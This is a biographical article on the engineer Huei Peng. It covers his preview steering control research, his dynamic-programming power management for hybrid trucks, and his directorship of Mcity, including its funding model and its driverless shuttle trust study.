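# Huei Peng: vehicle control engineer at the University of Michigan and director of Mcity, 2016 to 2021

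## What was Huei Peng's career, and whom did he teach and work with?

Huei Peng (1962–2022) was a mechanical engineer who worked on the computer control of road vehicles at the University of Michigan for almost three decades. He held the Roger L. McCarthy professorship of mechanical engineering and, from 2016 to 2021, directed Mcity, the university's public-private partnership on connected and automated vehicles, which runs a test facility of the same name in Ann Arbor. Engineers in his field remember him for his work on automatic steering, vehicle safety systems and hybrid powertrain design, and for a proposal late in his career on how to test automated vehicles before they use public roads.

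In an automated vehicle, a computer does some or all of the driving. A highly automated vehicle can drive without human help under set conditions, such as on certain streets in good weather. A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment, such as a traffic signal that broadcasts when it will change. A car can be automated, connected or both, and Peng worked on both technologies.

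### What a vehicle control engineer does

Control engineers try to make machines behave as intended despite outside disturbances. In *Future Directions in Control*, the Caltech engineer Richard Murray (2016) reduces the subject to a loop of sensing, computation and actuation, using a car's speed as the example. A sensor measures the speed. A controller, which in a modern car is a program on a small computer, compares the measurement with the speed the driver has set and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the device that opens the throttle, applies the correction. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second. This return of the result to the controller is called feedback. It lets the car roughly hold its speed on a hill or in a headwind, even though the controller has no information about either.

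The simplest rule for the controller is to add throttle in proportion to the error. If the driver sets 65 miles per hour and a hill drags the car down to 62, the error $e$ is 3, and the extra throttle is $u = Ke$ for some fixed number $K$. Most of the difficulty is already visible in the choice of $K$. If it is too small, the car sags on every hill. If it is too large, trouble comes from the engine's delay in responding: the correction carries on after the car has recovered, the speed overshoots, and the car surges back and forth around 65. In steering, the same mistake makes a car weave across its lane. (The rule also never quite gets the car back to 65 on a long hill, since no error would mean no extra throttle. Engineers usually add a second term that keeps growing for as long as any error remains.)

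Optimal control replaces this hand-tuning with a calculation. The engineer writes down a cost and then looks for the control actions over time that make it as low as possible. For the cruise control it might be

$$J = \int_0^T \left( q\,e(t)^2 + r\,u(t)^2 \right) dt,$$

where $q$ is the penalty on being off the set speed and $r$ the penalty on using the throttle hard. Raising $q$ relative to $r$ gives tight tracking and a jerky ride, and lowering it gives the reverse. The answer is only as good as the cost and the mathematical model of the car that go into it, which is why so much of a control engineer's time goes into models. In Peng's steering research the error was the car's distance from its intended path, and in the hybrid work the main cost was fuel.

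Michigan Engineering's *Remembering Huei Peng* describes the center of Peng's research as optimal and adaptive control. An adaptive controller revises its own settings as the vehicle changes, such as when a truck takes on a load. Peng's instructor biography for an online course, Coursera's *Huei Peng*, also lists models of human drivers among his interests over two decades, with a special focus on how people err. Driver error matters in designing safety systems because a collision warning relies on the driver to act, and the driver may brake late or steer the wrong way.

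### From Taipei to Ann Arbor

Peng came from Taipei and studied mechanical engineering, earning a bachelor's degree at National Taiwan University in 1984, a master's at Pennsylvania State University in 1988 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. His adviser at Berkeley was Masayoshi Tomizuka, whose Mechanical Systems Control Laboratory then had more than 20 students.

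The fullest account of those years is in the memorial pages of the *DSCD Newsletter* (2022), the bulletin of the Dynamic Systems and Control Division of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Friends and colleagues wrote the tributes within weeks of Peng's death, so their praise should be discounted somewhat, but the details they give are more useful. Tomizuka recalled that Peng arrived in 1988, just as Berkeley was starting PATH, a California research program on automated highways. He said Peng became the program's first graduate researcher on lateral control, the automatic steering that keeps a vehicle on its intended path. Tomizuka called the resulting thesis "the bible" for later students who worked on the problem.

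Tony Phillips, a fellow student in the laboratory who later went to Ford, recalled that time with Tomizuka was scarce, so he took homework problems and half-formed research ideas to Peng and another student, George Chiu. He remembered that Peng always made time for him.

Peng joined the Michigan faculty in 1993 and stayed until his death on 17 November 2022. (Those are the university's dates; the ASME obituary gives 1994 and 18 November, though a tribute a few pages later in the same newsletter has Peng starting in August 1993.)

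### Posts at Michigan and beyond

Peng's first administrative jobs were in education. He directed the Automotive Engineering Program from 2002 to 2007, then was executive director of InterPro, the college's office for interdisciplinary and professional engineering degrees, until 2011. ASME also credits him with running a degree program in global automotive and manufacturing engineering, and says his work in these roles mainly benefited continuing education students. InterPro helped lay the groundwork for what is now the college's Integrative Systems + Design division.

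Peng's research remained broad while he ran the automotive program. IFAC's *Huei Peng*, a biography that the International Federation of Automatic Control carried during that time, lists topics including automated highways, active suspensions, rollover prevention, adaptive cruise control, collision avoidance, automatic transmissions and fuel cell vehicles. He had more than 130 technical publications at that point and more than 300 by 2022.

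From 2011 to 2016 Peng was the US director of the Clean Vehicle Consortium, part of the US-China Clean Energy Research Center. The US Department of Energy sponsored the American side, and the consortium supported more than 30 research projects on cleaner vehicles. Peng already had ties to China. Tsinghua University made him a visiting Changjiang Scholar in 2010. In the ASME newsletter, Fan Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University described two decades of joint research with Peng's group and said Peng helped start the joint venture in Shanghai between Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

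Peng also did a good deal of unpaid work for his profession. He joined the executive committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Dynamic Systems and Control Division as secretary in 2004 and chaired it in 2012–2013. The division sponsors conferences and journals on control research and gives awards in the field. Peng also sat on its committees for bylaws, nominations and honors, and was serving on two of them when he died. He presented papers at every meeting of the International Symposium on Advanced Vehicle Control (AVEC) from 1996 on, according to its organizers. He ran the local arrangements for the 2000 meeting in Ann Arbor and chaired the scientific committee for the 2006 meeting in Taiwan.

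Peng spent most of his last years in administration directing Mcity. In October 2020 Governor Gretchen Whitmer also appointed him to a one-year term on the Michigan Council on Future Mobility and Electrification. He stepped down from Mcity in 2021 and returned to regular faculty work. His successor, Henry Liu, wrote in Mcity's *In Memory of Huei Peng* (2022) that the partnership was still funding Peng's research.

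### Students

Forty-five people completed doctorates under Peng, according to ASME, or about three every two years of his time at Michigan. Both ASME and the university report that he counted it among his proudest achievements that more than half of these students had each published at least one paper with over 100 citations. Citation counts run higher in crowded fields such as batteries and hybrid vehicles, so the figure reflects the choice of topic as well as the quality of the student. Michigan Engineering says Peng set high expectations and then helped students exceed them by picking new topics where a good result would matter.

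Yuxiao Chen gave the most detailed account of being Peng's student. Chen joined the laboratory as a doctoral student in 2013, stayed five years, and was at the chipmaker Nvidia by 2022. When Chen was not working hard, Peng talked about grit. At other times, Peng advised Chen to slow down and think more about "why" and "what". Chen also wrote of being inspired by Peng's 100-hour working weeks.

Daofei Li first met Peng as an undergraduate at Jilin University around 2002, heard him lecture again in Shanghai, and in 2014 came to the Michigan laboratory for two years as a visiting scholar. Li, later at Zhejiang University, remembered many one-to-one meetings about research, from planning it to carrying it out. Hsi-Fan Liao, who took Peng's courses and did projects on automated vehicles as a master's student, said they led to a change of career path. A former student whom ASME does not name recalled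 a quiet teacher who made students laugh in every class with one dry remark.

Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, added that Peng was "never afraid to share sharp opinions". Moura resisted some of them at the time and came to understand them later.

### Collaborators and textbooks

Galip Ulsoy was Peng's longest-standing close colleague at Michigan. The two advised students and wrote papers together for about 30 years, according to Ulsoy. They also wrote the graduate textbook *Automotive Control Systems* (2012) with Melih Cakmakci.

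Peng worked with Anna Stefanopoulou on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. When she arrived at Michigan, he encouraged her to start research on them, and the two toured companies and national laboratories to find out what equipment they would need. They published *Control of Fuel Cell Power Systems* with Jay Pukrushpan in 2004. The book deals with how to keep the air supply, temperature and humidity of a car's fuel cell right from moment to moment, a problem on which the existing research was scattered across hundreds of papers. Tomizuka, who thought the field was held back more by a lack of good models than by a lack of control algorithms, thought the book was the first to offer a model that a control engineer could readily understand and use. Peng and Stefanopoulou later worked on a Department of Energy education project that produced new courses on batteries and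 hybrid vehicles.

Two other Michigan control engineers worked with Peng on hybrids. Jessy Grizzle co-wrote a 2003 paper with Peng, Chan-Chiao Lin and Jun-Mo Kang on how a hybrid truck should divide work between its engine and electric motor. Jing Sun shared a 2015 patent application with Peng and Xiaowu Zhang on the layout of hybrids that use several sets of planetary gears. Peng's best-known partner in his research on automated vehicles was Ding Zhao. Together they developed accelerated evaluation, a way to estimate a vehicle's crash rate from deliberately risky encounters.

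Peng published a third textbook, on the dynamics and control of automatic transmissions, with Shushan Bai and Joel Maguire in 2013. The fourth book counted in the obituaries is a volume of ASME conference papers from 1995 that he edited with Jeffrey Freeman.

### Honors

In 2019, ASME gave Peng the Rufus Oldenburger Medal and the Yasundo Takahashi Education Award. The medal recognizes outstanding achievements in automatic control, and the obituary presents it as the most notable honor of his lifetime. The education award goes every two years to a member of ASME's Dynamic Systems and Control Division for either sustained contributions to education or a single major one. The society counts textbooks and new courses as well as classroom work, and Peng had plenty of both.

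A year earlier he had been the division's Nyquist Lecturer. According to ASME's *Nyquist Lecturer*, the division's incoming chair picks the speaker after asking members for suggestions. Ulsoy gave the lecture in 2013 and Stefanopoulou in 2024.

Peng became a fellow of ASME in 2008 and of the Society of Automotive Engineers in 2013. Both societies grant this senior grade of membership for professional achievement. The division also gave him its Michael J. Rabins Leadership Award in 2016.

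Peng's last major honor, the Soichiro Honda Medal, came after his death. ASME set up the medal in 1983 with money from the Honda Motor Company to reward engineering contributions that improve personal transportation. The rules base the award on the brilliance of the achievement or the overall effect of a series of contributions, not on the individual. ASME's *Soichiro Honda Medal* lists Peng as the 2023 medalist, four years after Tomizuka received it.

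## What did he contribute to vehicle control and hybrid powertrains?

Peng's doctoral research for PATH at Berkeley started from a weakness of feedback steering. A feedback controller acts only on an error that already exists, so at the start of a bend the car has to drift off its line before the wheels turn. A higher gain (the $K$ of the cruise control example) shortens the drift but gives a rougher ride. Human drivers avoid most of this problem by looking ahead. In *Optimal Preview Control for Vehicle Lateral Guidance*, Peng and Tomizuka (1991) cite earlier research concluding that drivers steer mostly by their view of the road ahead and use feedback only to remove the remaining error.

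### Steering with a preview of the road

Preview control divides the work in much the same way. In slightly simplified notation, the angle of the front wheels is

$$\delta(t) = -K\,x(t) - \int_0^{T} F_1(\tau)\,w(t+\tau)\,d\tau - F_2\,w(t+T).$$

Here $x$ describes the car's present state, including its distance from the lane center and its heading error, and $w$ is the curvature of the road. The first term is ordinary feedback. The second adds up the curvature over the next $T$ seconds, weighting each moment separately, so that the wheels begin to turn before the car reaches a bend. The third covers the road beyond the preview. In their simulations, Peng and Tomizuka assumed that this stretch kept the same curvature as the road at the end of the preview.

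The method needs numerical data on the road's curvature rather than an image of the road. Peng and Tomizuka pointed out that transportation agencies already had this data, and that a car could store it in a database or read it from magnets in the pavement.

The gains $K$, $F_1$ and $F_2$ all come from minimizing a single cost. Leaving out its terms for heading and accumulated error, it has the form

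$$J = \int \left( W_a(\omega)\,|a|^2 + W_y(\omega)\,|y|^2 + |\delta|^2 \right) d\omega,$$

where $y$ is the tracking error and $\omega$ is frequency. A car rounding a bend must accelerate sideways, so $a$ counts only the acceleration beyond what the bend itself demands. The weights vary with frequency, which is why engineers call the cost frequency-shaped. Published standards on ride comfort help in choosing $W_a$, so that the cost falls on motion passengers actually notice. $W_y$ shrinks at high frequencies, where most of the apparent error is sensor noise.

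Preview reduced both the tracking error and the harsh sideways motion. In simulation, at speeds up to 40 meters a second, the error stayed under 20 cm, even with a 30-meter patch of ice in the middle of a curve, provided the gains were adjusted to the road surface. With fixed gains, the error on the ice reached 30 cm. Extending the preview beyond half a second brought negligible improvement, and with a full second the simulated car first steered slightly away from the bend. *Preview Control for Vehicle Lateral Guidance in Highway Automation* (Peng and Tomizuka, 1993) is the journal version of the theory.

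### The Berkeley track tests

*Experimental Automatic Lateral Control System for an Automobile* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of automatic steering in a 1988 Toyota Celica on a 480-meter track. A person worked the accelerator and brake. Magnetic sensors under the front bumper measured the field of magnets buried a meter apart along the center of the lane, and the strength of the field gave the car's sideways position. The order of the magnets' north and south poles formed a binary code for the next curve. The track was so short that the code had room only for an identifying number, which the computer used to look up the curve's shape in memory.

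The tightest bend on the main test path had a radius of 74 meters, while California recommends at least 914 meters for urban freeways. The car stayed within 16 cm of its line at about 50 km/h, and within about 12 cm on a gentler winding path at 60 km/h. Without preview, it could not follow the 74-meter bend at 50 km/h, even when the controller added the correct steering angle for the curvature directly under the car. This is the most persuasive result in the report because it isolates the effect of preview, which was Peng's part of the design.

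The choice of feedback controller mattered much less. The team tested the same preview terms with both the frequency-shaped controller and a conventional one, which responds to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The two tracked about equally well. The frequency-shaped controller gave a smoother ride and coped better with misaligned magnets, but it was more sensitive to faults in the steering sensor. On the winding path, the car at first wandered by more than 30 cm. After lengthy analysis, the team traced this to a 0.2-degree offset in the measured steering angle.

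Peng and colleagues also tested the car with soft front tires, a wet road, an extra 227 kg of load and two missing magnets. The car stayed on course, although the missing magnets made it shift suddenly sideways by about 13 cm. They ran all the tests at 70 km/h or less, so the evidence for highway speeds still came from simulation.

Some accounts of Peng's career say the steering system had a standard deviation of half an inch (1.3 cm). That figure is not in the track results, which list peak errors that are not directly comparable with a standard deviation. The report does put the standard deviation of the magnetic sensor's error at under 1 cm, so someone may have confused the accuracy of the car's position measurements with the accuracy of its steering.

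### Driver models and rollover

Preview is also useful for modeling human drivers. Engineers need a simulated driver to test a safety system in simulation, and the standard model at the time steered by minimizing the predicted error at several points on the road ahead. Ungoren and Peng (2005), in *An adaptive lateral preview driver model*, added an adjustable driving style. Their model predicts the vehicle's motion over a short window and picks the steering with the lowest total penalty. One parameter sets how heavily sideways displacement is penalized relative to pointing in the wrong direction. They collected simulator data from 22 people and tuned the model to three representative drivers. This shows that one model can reproduce different styles, but not that it would predict a new driver's behavior.

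Peng's safety research also covered rollover and how to coordinate a vehicle's separate chassis control systems. Taehyun Shim of the University of Michigan-Dearborn singled out both in the ASME tributes.

### Engine or motor?

In a parallel hybrid, an engine and an electric motor can both drive the wheels, and a controller must continually set how much power each supplies. *Power Management Strategy for a Parallel Hybrid Electric Truck* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2002; journal version 2003) presents a way to do this for a medium-duty delivery truck. Their hypothetical hybrid replaced the truck's 7.3-liter V8 diesel with a 5.5-liter V6, a 49 kW motor and a lead-acid battery.

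They began with rules that an experienced engineer might write. The motor drives alone at low power, where the diesel is inefficient, the engine drives alone in the middle range, and the motor helps at high power. If the battery falls below 55% charge, the engine recharges it to 60%. In simulation, these rules raised fuel economy by 27%, from 10.34 to 13.11 miles per gallon. Soot fell by about a tenth, but nitrogen oxides (NOx) rose by 8% because the smaller engine worked harder. They could not tell from these results how much better another controller could do.

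To find out, Lin and colleagues wrote down a cost for a whole driving cycle, a standard record of speed second by second:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left[ \text{fuel}(k) + \mu\,\text{NOx}(k) + \nu\,\text{PM}(k) \right] + \alpha \left( \text{SOC}(N) - \text{SOC}_f \right)^2$$

PM is particulate matter, mainly soot, and SOC is the battery's state of charge. The numbers $\mu$ and $\nu$ set how many grams of fuel a gram of each pollutant counts as. The last term penalizes ending the trip with a charge different from the target $\text{SOC}_f$, which was the starting charge. Without that term, the plan with the lowest total would drain the battery, because using electricity would add nothing to the total.

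Dynamic programming finds the best plan, such as the one that uses the least fuel, by working backwards. In an invented example, a truck covers two equal stretches of road that need 10 kW and 30 kW. Running the engine at 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 kW for one stretch uses 0, 4, 6, 9 or 13 units of fuel. The battery loses no energy and must end with the charge it started with. The method begins with the second stretch. For each charge the battery might hold at the start of that stretch, only one engine setting restores the original charge, and its fuel use is known. The method then adds the fuel used to reach that charge in the first stretch.

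| Engine, first stretch | Battery after first stretch | Engine, second stretch | Total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 10 below start | 40 kW | 0 + 13 = 13 |
| 10 kW | unchanged | 30 kW | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 20 kW | 10 above start | 20 kW | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 30 kW | 20 above start | 10 kW | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 40 kW | 30 above start | 0 kW | 13 + 0 = 13 |

(The battery column is in kilowatts sustained for one stretch.) Following the demand costs 13, and a steady 20 kW costs 12, the minimum.

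With two stretches, one could list every plan, but a thousand one-second steps with five engine settings give $5^{1000}$ plans, too many to list. Working backwards keeps only the best way to finish from each battery level at each second, since how the truck reached that level no longer matters. The computation still grows rapidly with the number of variables in the model, so Lin and colleagues cut their truck model from 24 variables to two, the gear and the battery charge. They then checked the resulting plan on the full model.

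When only fuel counted, the optimum was 13.71 miles per gallon, about 5% better than the hand-written rules. Unlike in the example above, the engine almost never charged the battery. This diesel was about equally efficient across medium and high power, so shifting work around gained little, and nearly all the electricity came from braking. When the optimization also penalized emissions, with $\mu = 40$ and $\nu = 800$, the engine did charge the battery at low loads. NOx fell by 17.3% and soot by 10.3%, while fuel economy fell by 3.67%.

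### Rules a truck can use

The calculation can't run in a truck on the road because it requires the speed and load for the rest of the trip. In the invented example, 20 kW is the right choice for the first stretch only because a hard stretch follows. If the second stretch needed no power, the truck would have burned 6 units of fuel when 4 would have been enough. The calculation also needed more computing power than a vehicle's computer had.

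Lin and colleagues studied the optimum so they could imitate it. They plotted the gear it chose against engine power and transmission speed, and the points fell into four regions with fairly clear borders, which became a new gear-shift map. The first version shifted far too often, so they added a penalty for each shift and ran the optimization again. They then plotted the engine's share of the power against the torque the driver requested. At low torque the engine also charged the battery, at medium torque it drove the vehicle alone, and at high torque the motor helped. They fitted a curve through these points and used it as the new rule for sharing power. To keep the battery's charge within range, they proposed using more electricity when the charge was high and less when it was low.

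The team derived the new rules from one driving cycle and tested them unchanged on three others. All the results are from simulation, and the changes are relative to the hand-written rules.

| Driving cycle | Fuel economy, old → new rules (mpg) | NOx | Soot | Share of gap to optimum closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original urban cycle | 13.16 → 12.82 | −15% | −5% | 47% |
| Suburban | 15.31 → 14.61 | −32% | −15% | 62% |
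| Interstate | 12.84 → 12.72 | −13% | −4% | 52% |
| City | 16.18 → 15.09 | −36% | −31% | 58% |

The last column uses the combined score of fuel and weighted emissions. Lin and colleagues put the improvement at 50–70% of the gap, which is slightly more than their own numbers support. The rules carried over well to unfamiliar cycles, which was the main thing to establish, but fuel economy got worse on all four. The score doesn't show this because fuel makes up less than a third of it under the chosen weights. The true optimum beat the old rules on fuel and both pollutants at once, so the extracted rules missed a fuel saving that was possible in principle.

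The procedure also applies to other kinds of truck. In *Optimization of Power Management Strategies for a Hydraulic Hybrid Medium Truck*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2002) applied dynamic programming to a truck with a hydraulic system in place of the electric one. A decade later, Zou and co-authors (2013) again extracted rules from dynamic programming, this time for a heavy-duty hybrid. Stochastic dynamic programming deals with the unknown road ahead differently, by minimizing the average cost over a family of random trips. Its solution depends only on the vehicle's present state, so a truck can use it directly.

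### From simulation to vehicles

Lin, Peng and colleagues (2003) worked with the manufacturer Eaton to test the method on a real truck, as they report in *Control System Development for an Advanced-Technology Medium-Duty Hybrid Electric Truck*. They again extracted a strategy from the dynamic programming solution, then ran it on a prototyping computer.

The larger claims of industrial use come from Tomizuka's tribute in the ASME newsletter. He listed five prototype or concept vehicles developed with the methodology: the International 4700 truck, hybrid concepts for the US Army's FMTV family of trucks, an Eaton hybrid for FedEx, Chrysler's Natrium fuel cell minivan and an Army truck called the FTTS. The Army, which had paid for the original study, was the intended user of the FMTV and FTTS vehicles. Tomizuka also wrote that Eaton had built and sold 1,000 buses in China based on the technology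 in the FedEx truck. The claim is plausible given the joint work with Eaton, but it should carry less weight than the truck tests. Tomizuka was Peng's former adviser and did not speak for Eaton, and the technical papers predate any such sales. It is also unclear how much of Peng's control strategy remained in the production buses.

### Designing power-split hybrids

For the delivery truck, the mechanical layout came first and the controller second. Peng's group later took on both together for power-split hybrids, in which planetary gears divide power between an engine, electric machines and the wheels. A planetary gear has a sun gear in the middle, a ring gear around it and a carrier that holds small gears between the two. Their speeds obey

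$$N_s\,\omega_s + N_r\,\omega_r = (N_s + N_r)\,\omega_c,$$

where $N_s$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of teeth on the sun and ring. If the wheels fix one speed, an electric machine can set a second, and the engine can then run at an efficient speed whatever the road speed. Toyota, GM and Ford all built hybrids around such gears. Heavier vehicles typically need more than one set, with clutches that change the connections for launching, towing or cruising.

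The designer has to choose which machine connects to which gear, where the clutches go, how large each component should be and when to switch modes. Tomizuka described a search through millions of combinations. For each candidate, the group solved for near-optimal control over the driving cycles used in federal fuel economy tests, subject to minimum acceleration from 0 to 60 and from 30 to 50 miles per hour. These solutions, which were not meant to run in a car, kept the comparison fair, since a good layout with a poor controller can easily look worse than a mediocre layout with a good one. Only dozens of designs survived and went on to a final screening with controllers that could run in real time.

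### Fuel cells and batteries

All of these optimizations depend on component models. The fuel cell model in Peng's 2004 book with Anna Stefanopoulou covers air supply, temperature and humidity. A compressor delivers the oxygen, electrical losses produce heat, and the reaction makes water. Protons drag some of that water across the cell.

Lin and colleagues called the battery perhaps the least understood part of their hybrid truck and modeled it simply as a voltage source with internal resistance. In 2012 Peng and co-workers compared twelve such circuit models against test data from batteries at various stages of wear. A battery management system uses these models to estimate the remaining charge and the battery's condition, which it cannot measure directly. Tomizuka thought the models were practical because they were simple enough for a controller to keep re-estimating their parameters from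 measurements as the battery ages.

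## What did he do as director of Mcity?

When the University of Michigan launched Mcity in May 2013 as the Mobility Transformation Center, it made Peng associate director. He was still running the American side of the clean vehicle consortium with China at the time. He became director in January 2016, according to Mcity's *Dr. Huei Peng named director of the Mobility Transformation Center* (2016).

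Companies pay to join the partnership, university researchers carry out the studies, and public agencies contribute money and take part in projects. The partnership's 32-acre test facility, Mcity, opened in July 2015. It became so much better known than the partnership that by 2017 the university had renamed the partnership Mcity too.

### The test facility

When the site opened, METRO Magazine reported that the university and the state transportation department had spent about $10 million on it. Roads and traffic equipment take up a little over 16 of the 32 acres. Mcity's *Combining real and virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) lists city and suburban streets with intersections, several lane layouts, sidewalks, bike lanes, signs, signals and simulated buildings. Some of the intersections can exchange data with vehicles.

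A closed site lets engineers stage a dangerous situation and repeat it. On public roads they would spend most of their time waiting for one, since American drivers have a crash serious enough to report to the police only about once every 530,000 miles. Before Peng's team put a driverless shuttle on campus roads, they sent it around a loop at the facility where it met a cyclist, cars crossing from the right and pedestrians approaching from either side. They then ran a similar loop in the other direction and repeated both in evening light, according to Mcity's case study of the project (2018). The tests put nobody outside the site at risk, but they could include only behavior the engineers had thought of.

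Any organization could rent the track, but members and the university's faculty and students had priority. Users logged nearly 4,400 hours there between January 2017 and late 2018, about 70% of them for testing.

### Who paid, and what they got for it

Companies joined Mcity in one of two tiers, paying $1 million over three years as Leadership Circle members or $150,000 as Affiliates. At the opening in 2015, Mcity had 15 Leadership Circle members and 33 Affiliates, whose pledges totaled nearly $20 million.

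Those terms ran out while Peng was director, so he had to persuade companies to sign up again. Eleven joined the Leadership Circle in October 2017, according to Mcity (2017), among them Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Intel and State Farm. By January 2018 there were also 42 Affiliates, as the University of Michigan's *Mcity announces Affiliate members in second phase of funding* records. Together they pledged $17.3 million, somewhat less than the first group. Mcity expected a few more Leadership Circle companies to follow, but Mcity's *Progress Report 2017–2018* (2018) still lists eleven, with the Affiliates up to 48. (The introduction to Zhao and Peng's *From the Lab to the Street*, an article in Hitachi's technical journal from January 2018, gives "more than 65" industry members. That is hard to square with these lists unless it includes companies from the first term.)

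Leadership Circle companies helped set Mcity's strategy and decide which research it funded. Affiliates had no say in either, and they received results and data later and sometimes only in part, according to Mcity (2021). Members of both tiers paid less to use the track. State Farm's representative said in 2017 that the company could encourage research "most useful to our customers and our business".

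So members openly bought influence over which questions researchers asked. The university had some protection against sponsors influencing the answers. Its rules, reproduced in *UM policies*, bar research agreements that would keep a sponsor's identity or a project's purpose secret. Under the same rules, the university normally refuses contracts that unreasonably restrict publication. "Normally" and "unreasonably" leave room for judgment, and a right to publish doesn't help researchers carry out a study that no sponsor wants.

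The money supported work across much of the university. At the end of 2018, 50 faculty members and more than 100 students were involved, on subjects as varied as motion sickness, low-cost satellite positioning and liability for crashes. Peng called the launch of Mcity "a grand experiment" in whether competing companies could work together, and he thought it had succeeded because they were exploring questions that no company or industry could answer alone. The renewals are decent evidence that members found it worthwhile, though the public might have picked different projects.

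How much research the fees paid for is surprisingly hard to pin down. The totals below all come from Mcity or the university.

| Date of figure | Total investment | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 and January 2018 | about $20 million | 40 |
| December 2018 | $26.5 million | 21 active at the time |
| December 2021 | nearly $30 million | more than 50 |
| December 2022 | – | nearly 90 in Peng's term |
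| 2025 | over $17.4 million | more than 86 since 2014 |

The count of nearly 90 is from Michigan Engineering's memorial to Peng, which also mentions more than a dozen white papers from his term. The last row is from Mcity's *Our Research Framework*. These figures can't all measure the same thing. The 2018 total explicitly includes development and deployment as well as research, which may explain the difference in money, but the project counts are still inconsistent.

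### The driverless shuttle

The project most closely tied to Peng's directorship was a study of whether people would trust a driverless vehicle. It began in June 2018, three months after fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in Arizona and California. *Mcity Driverless Shuttle* (Kolodge, Cicotte and Peng, 2020) reports the results.

Mcity ran two 11-seat electric shuttles from the French company Navya on a one-mile loop of the university's North Campus. They linked a research complex with more distant parking and a bus stop. Their top speed was 12 miles per hour. The service ran on weekdays from 4 June to 24 August 2018, from 5 November 2018 to 24 May 2019, and from 22 August to mid-December 2019, with gaps for construction. Only students, staff, faculty and their guests could ride, and children were not allowed. The shuttles had no steering wheel or pedals, so Mcity needed an exemption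 from federal safety standards to use them on public roads.

A safety conductor with a hand-held controller was always on board. Conductors trained for at least 14 hours at the test facility and two weeks on the route. They worked shifts of about four hours because watching a machine that rarely fails is tiring. A shuttle never failed to act in a way that required a conductor to step in. Mcity later counted more than 16,000 trips, or roughly 16,000 miles. Human drivers crash so rarely that this distance is far too short to show that the shuttles were safer.

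The market research firm J.D. Power worked with Mcity to design an online survey for riders and for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had encountered the shuttle. Cameras and microphones recorded what happened inside and around the shuttle. Mcity had hoped for 10,000 riders and 1,500 usable surveys. It got about 6,000 riders, 318 of whom responded, along with 60 non-riders.

Of the riders, 86% said they trusted the shuttle, 4% did not and 10% were unsure. Among non-riders, 66% trusted it. If these had been random samples, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for riders and 12 for non-riders, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap. But people chose whether to board and whether to respond. Riders' main reasons for boarding were curiosity and an interest in automated vehicles, so people who already trusted the technology were probably more likely to board.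 The white paper gives no trust figure from before the ride, so its figures don't show how much of the gap came from riding. It does report that 64% of riders said the experience had made them more interested in self-driving vehicles. That is closer to a measure of change, but it relies on riders' own accounts.

The conductors also make the result harder to interpret. *User Experience and Analysis of an Autonomous Shuttle Service* cites a survey in which two-thirds of riders said they would board an automated bus with an employee on it, but only 13% would board one without. At Mcity, the conductors regularly stopped the shuttle by hand for people waiting at crosswalks, because the software would have stopped later and more abruptly. Some of the smoothness that riders were judging therefore came from the conductors' driving.

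In Mcity (2020), Peng said that riders' trust in the shuttle, at a time when confidence in self-driving cars was falling nationally, showed the importance of careful preparation and oversight. He may well have been right, but the study did not compare the shuttle with one run less carefully, and a national survey about self-driving cars measures confidence in something quite different from a 10-mile-an-hour shuttle on a campus loop.

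The findings on usefulness are more convincing, partly because they were unwelcome. Most respondents had ridden only once, and the shuttle mainly replaced walking. When asked what to improve, 71% of riders chose speed. The stops were poorly placed for most people's daily routines. The white paper says plainly that the service failed to attract repeat riders, even though Navya and J.D. Power were both Mcity members, corporate members had helped to buy the shuttles, and J.D. Power's Kristin Kolodge was the first author. Two university committees, one for research on human subjects and one for autonomous systems, had also reviewed the project.

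### Simulated traffic on a real track

Henry Liu, a Michigan civil engineer, led the development of augmented reality testing at Mcity. A real car drives on the empty track while a computer simulates other vehicles around it and broadcasts their positions to the car by radio. An onlooker might see the car stop several yards short of a traffic light, behind a vehicle that exists only in the simulation. If the car makes a mistake, there is no real vehicle for it to hit. Liu and Yiheng Feng, who developed the system with him, estimated that it could speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times, depending on the scenario, at almost no cost beyond the real vehicle. Since the car receives the simulated traffic as data, the method mostly tests its decisions and doesn't show whether its cameras would have spotted a real vehicle. Peng welcomed the method in 2018, saying that most testing strategies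 at the time fell short of what driverless vehicles needed.

### Peng's case for connected vehicles

Peng publicly and repeatedly argued that automated vehicles should also be connected. He made the case most fully in an article for The Conversation, which Route Fifty reprinted as *Saving lives by letting cars talk to each other* (2016). The article appeared a few months after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a tractor-trailer crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver.

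Peng noted that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser beams) detect only what is in their line of sight. In Michigan Public's *Future cars will communicate with each other, making self-driving vehicles safer* (2016), he put their range at about 300 feet. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi, would let each vehicle send its position, speed and direction to others ten times a second over a range of at least 1,000 feet, even through snow or fog. At those ranges, a car traveling at 65 miles per hour would get about ten seconds' warning of a stationary hazard instead of three. It could also receive signals from a vehicle coming over a hill or about to run a red light. Peng thought the Tesla crash might not have happened if the car and the truck could have communicated.

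The radio helps only when both vehicles have one. If a tenth of vehicles carry it, two vehicles that meet by chance will both have it only 1% of the time, rising to 25% if half carry it. Early buyers therefore get little for their money, which is a good reason for a government to require the equipment. The US Department of Transportation was then preparing to propose such a rule.

Peng acknowledged in his director's letter for the 2017–2018 progress report that the rule had stalled, and said it was unclear whether the industry would choose DSRC or a rival based on cellular technology. He still wanted DSRC on the road as soon as possible, because it was the only option readily available and he expected more people to die if it was delayed. Since 2023 the university's Transportation Research Institute has been updating Ann Arbor's large network of connected vehicles and roadside equipment with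 the cellular technology, with engineering support from Mcity. Ann Arbor is moving away from the technology Peng backed, although his argument for connecting vehicles applies to both.

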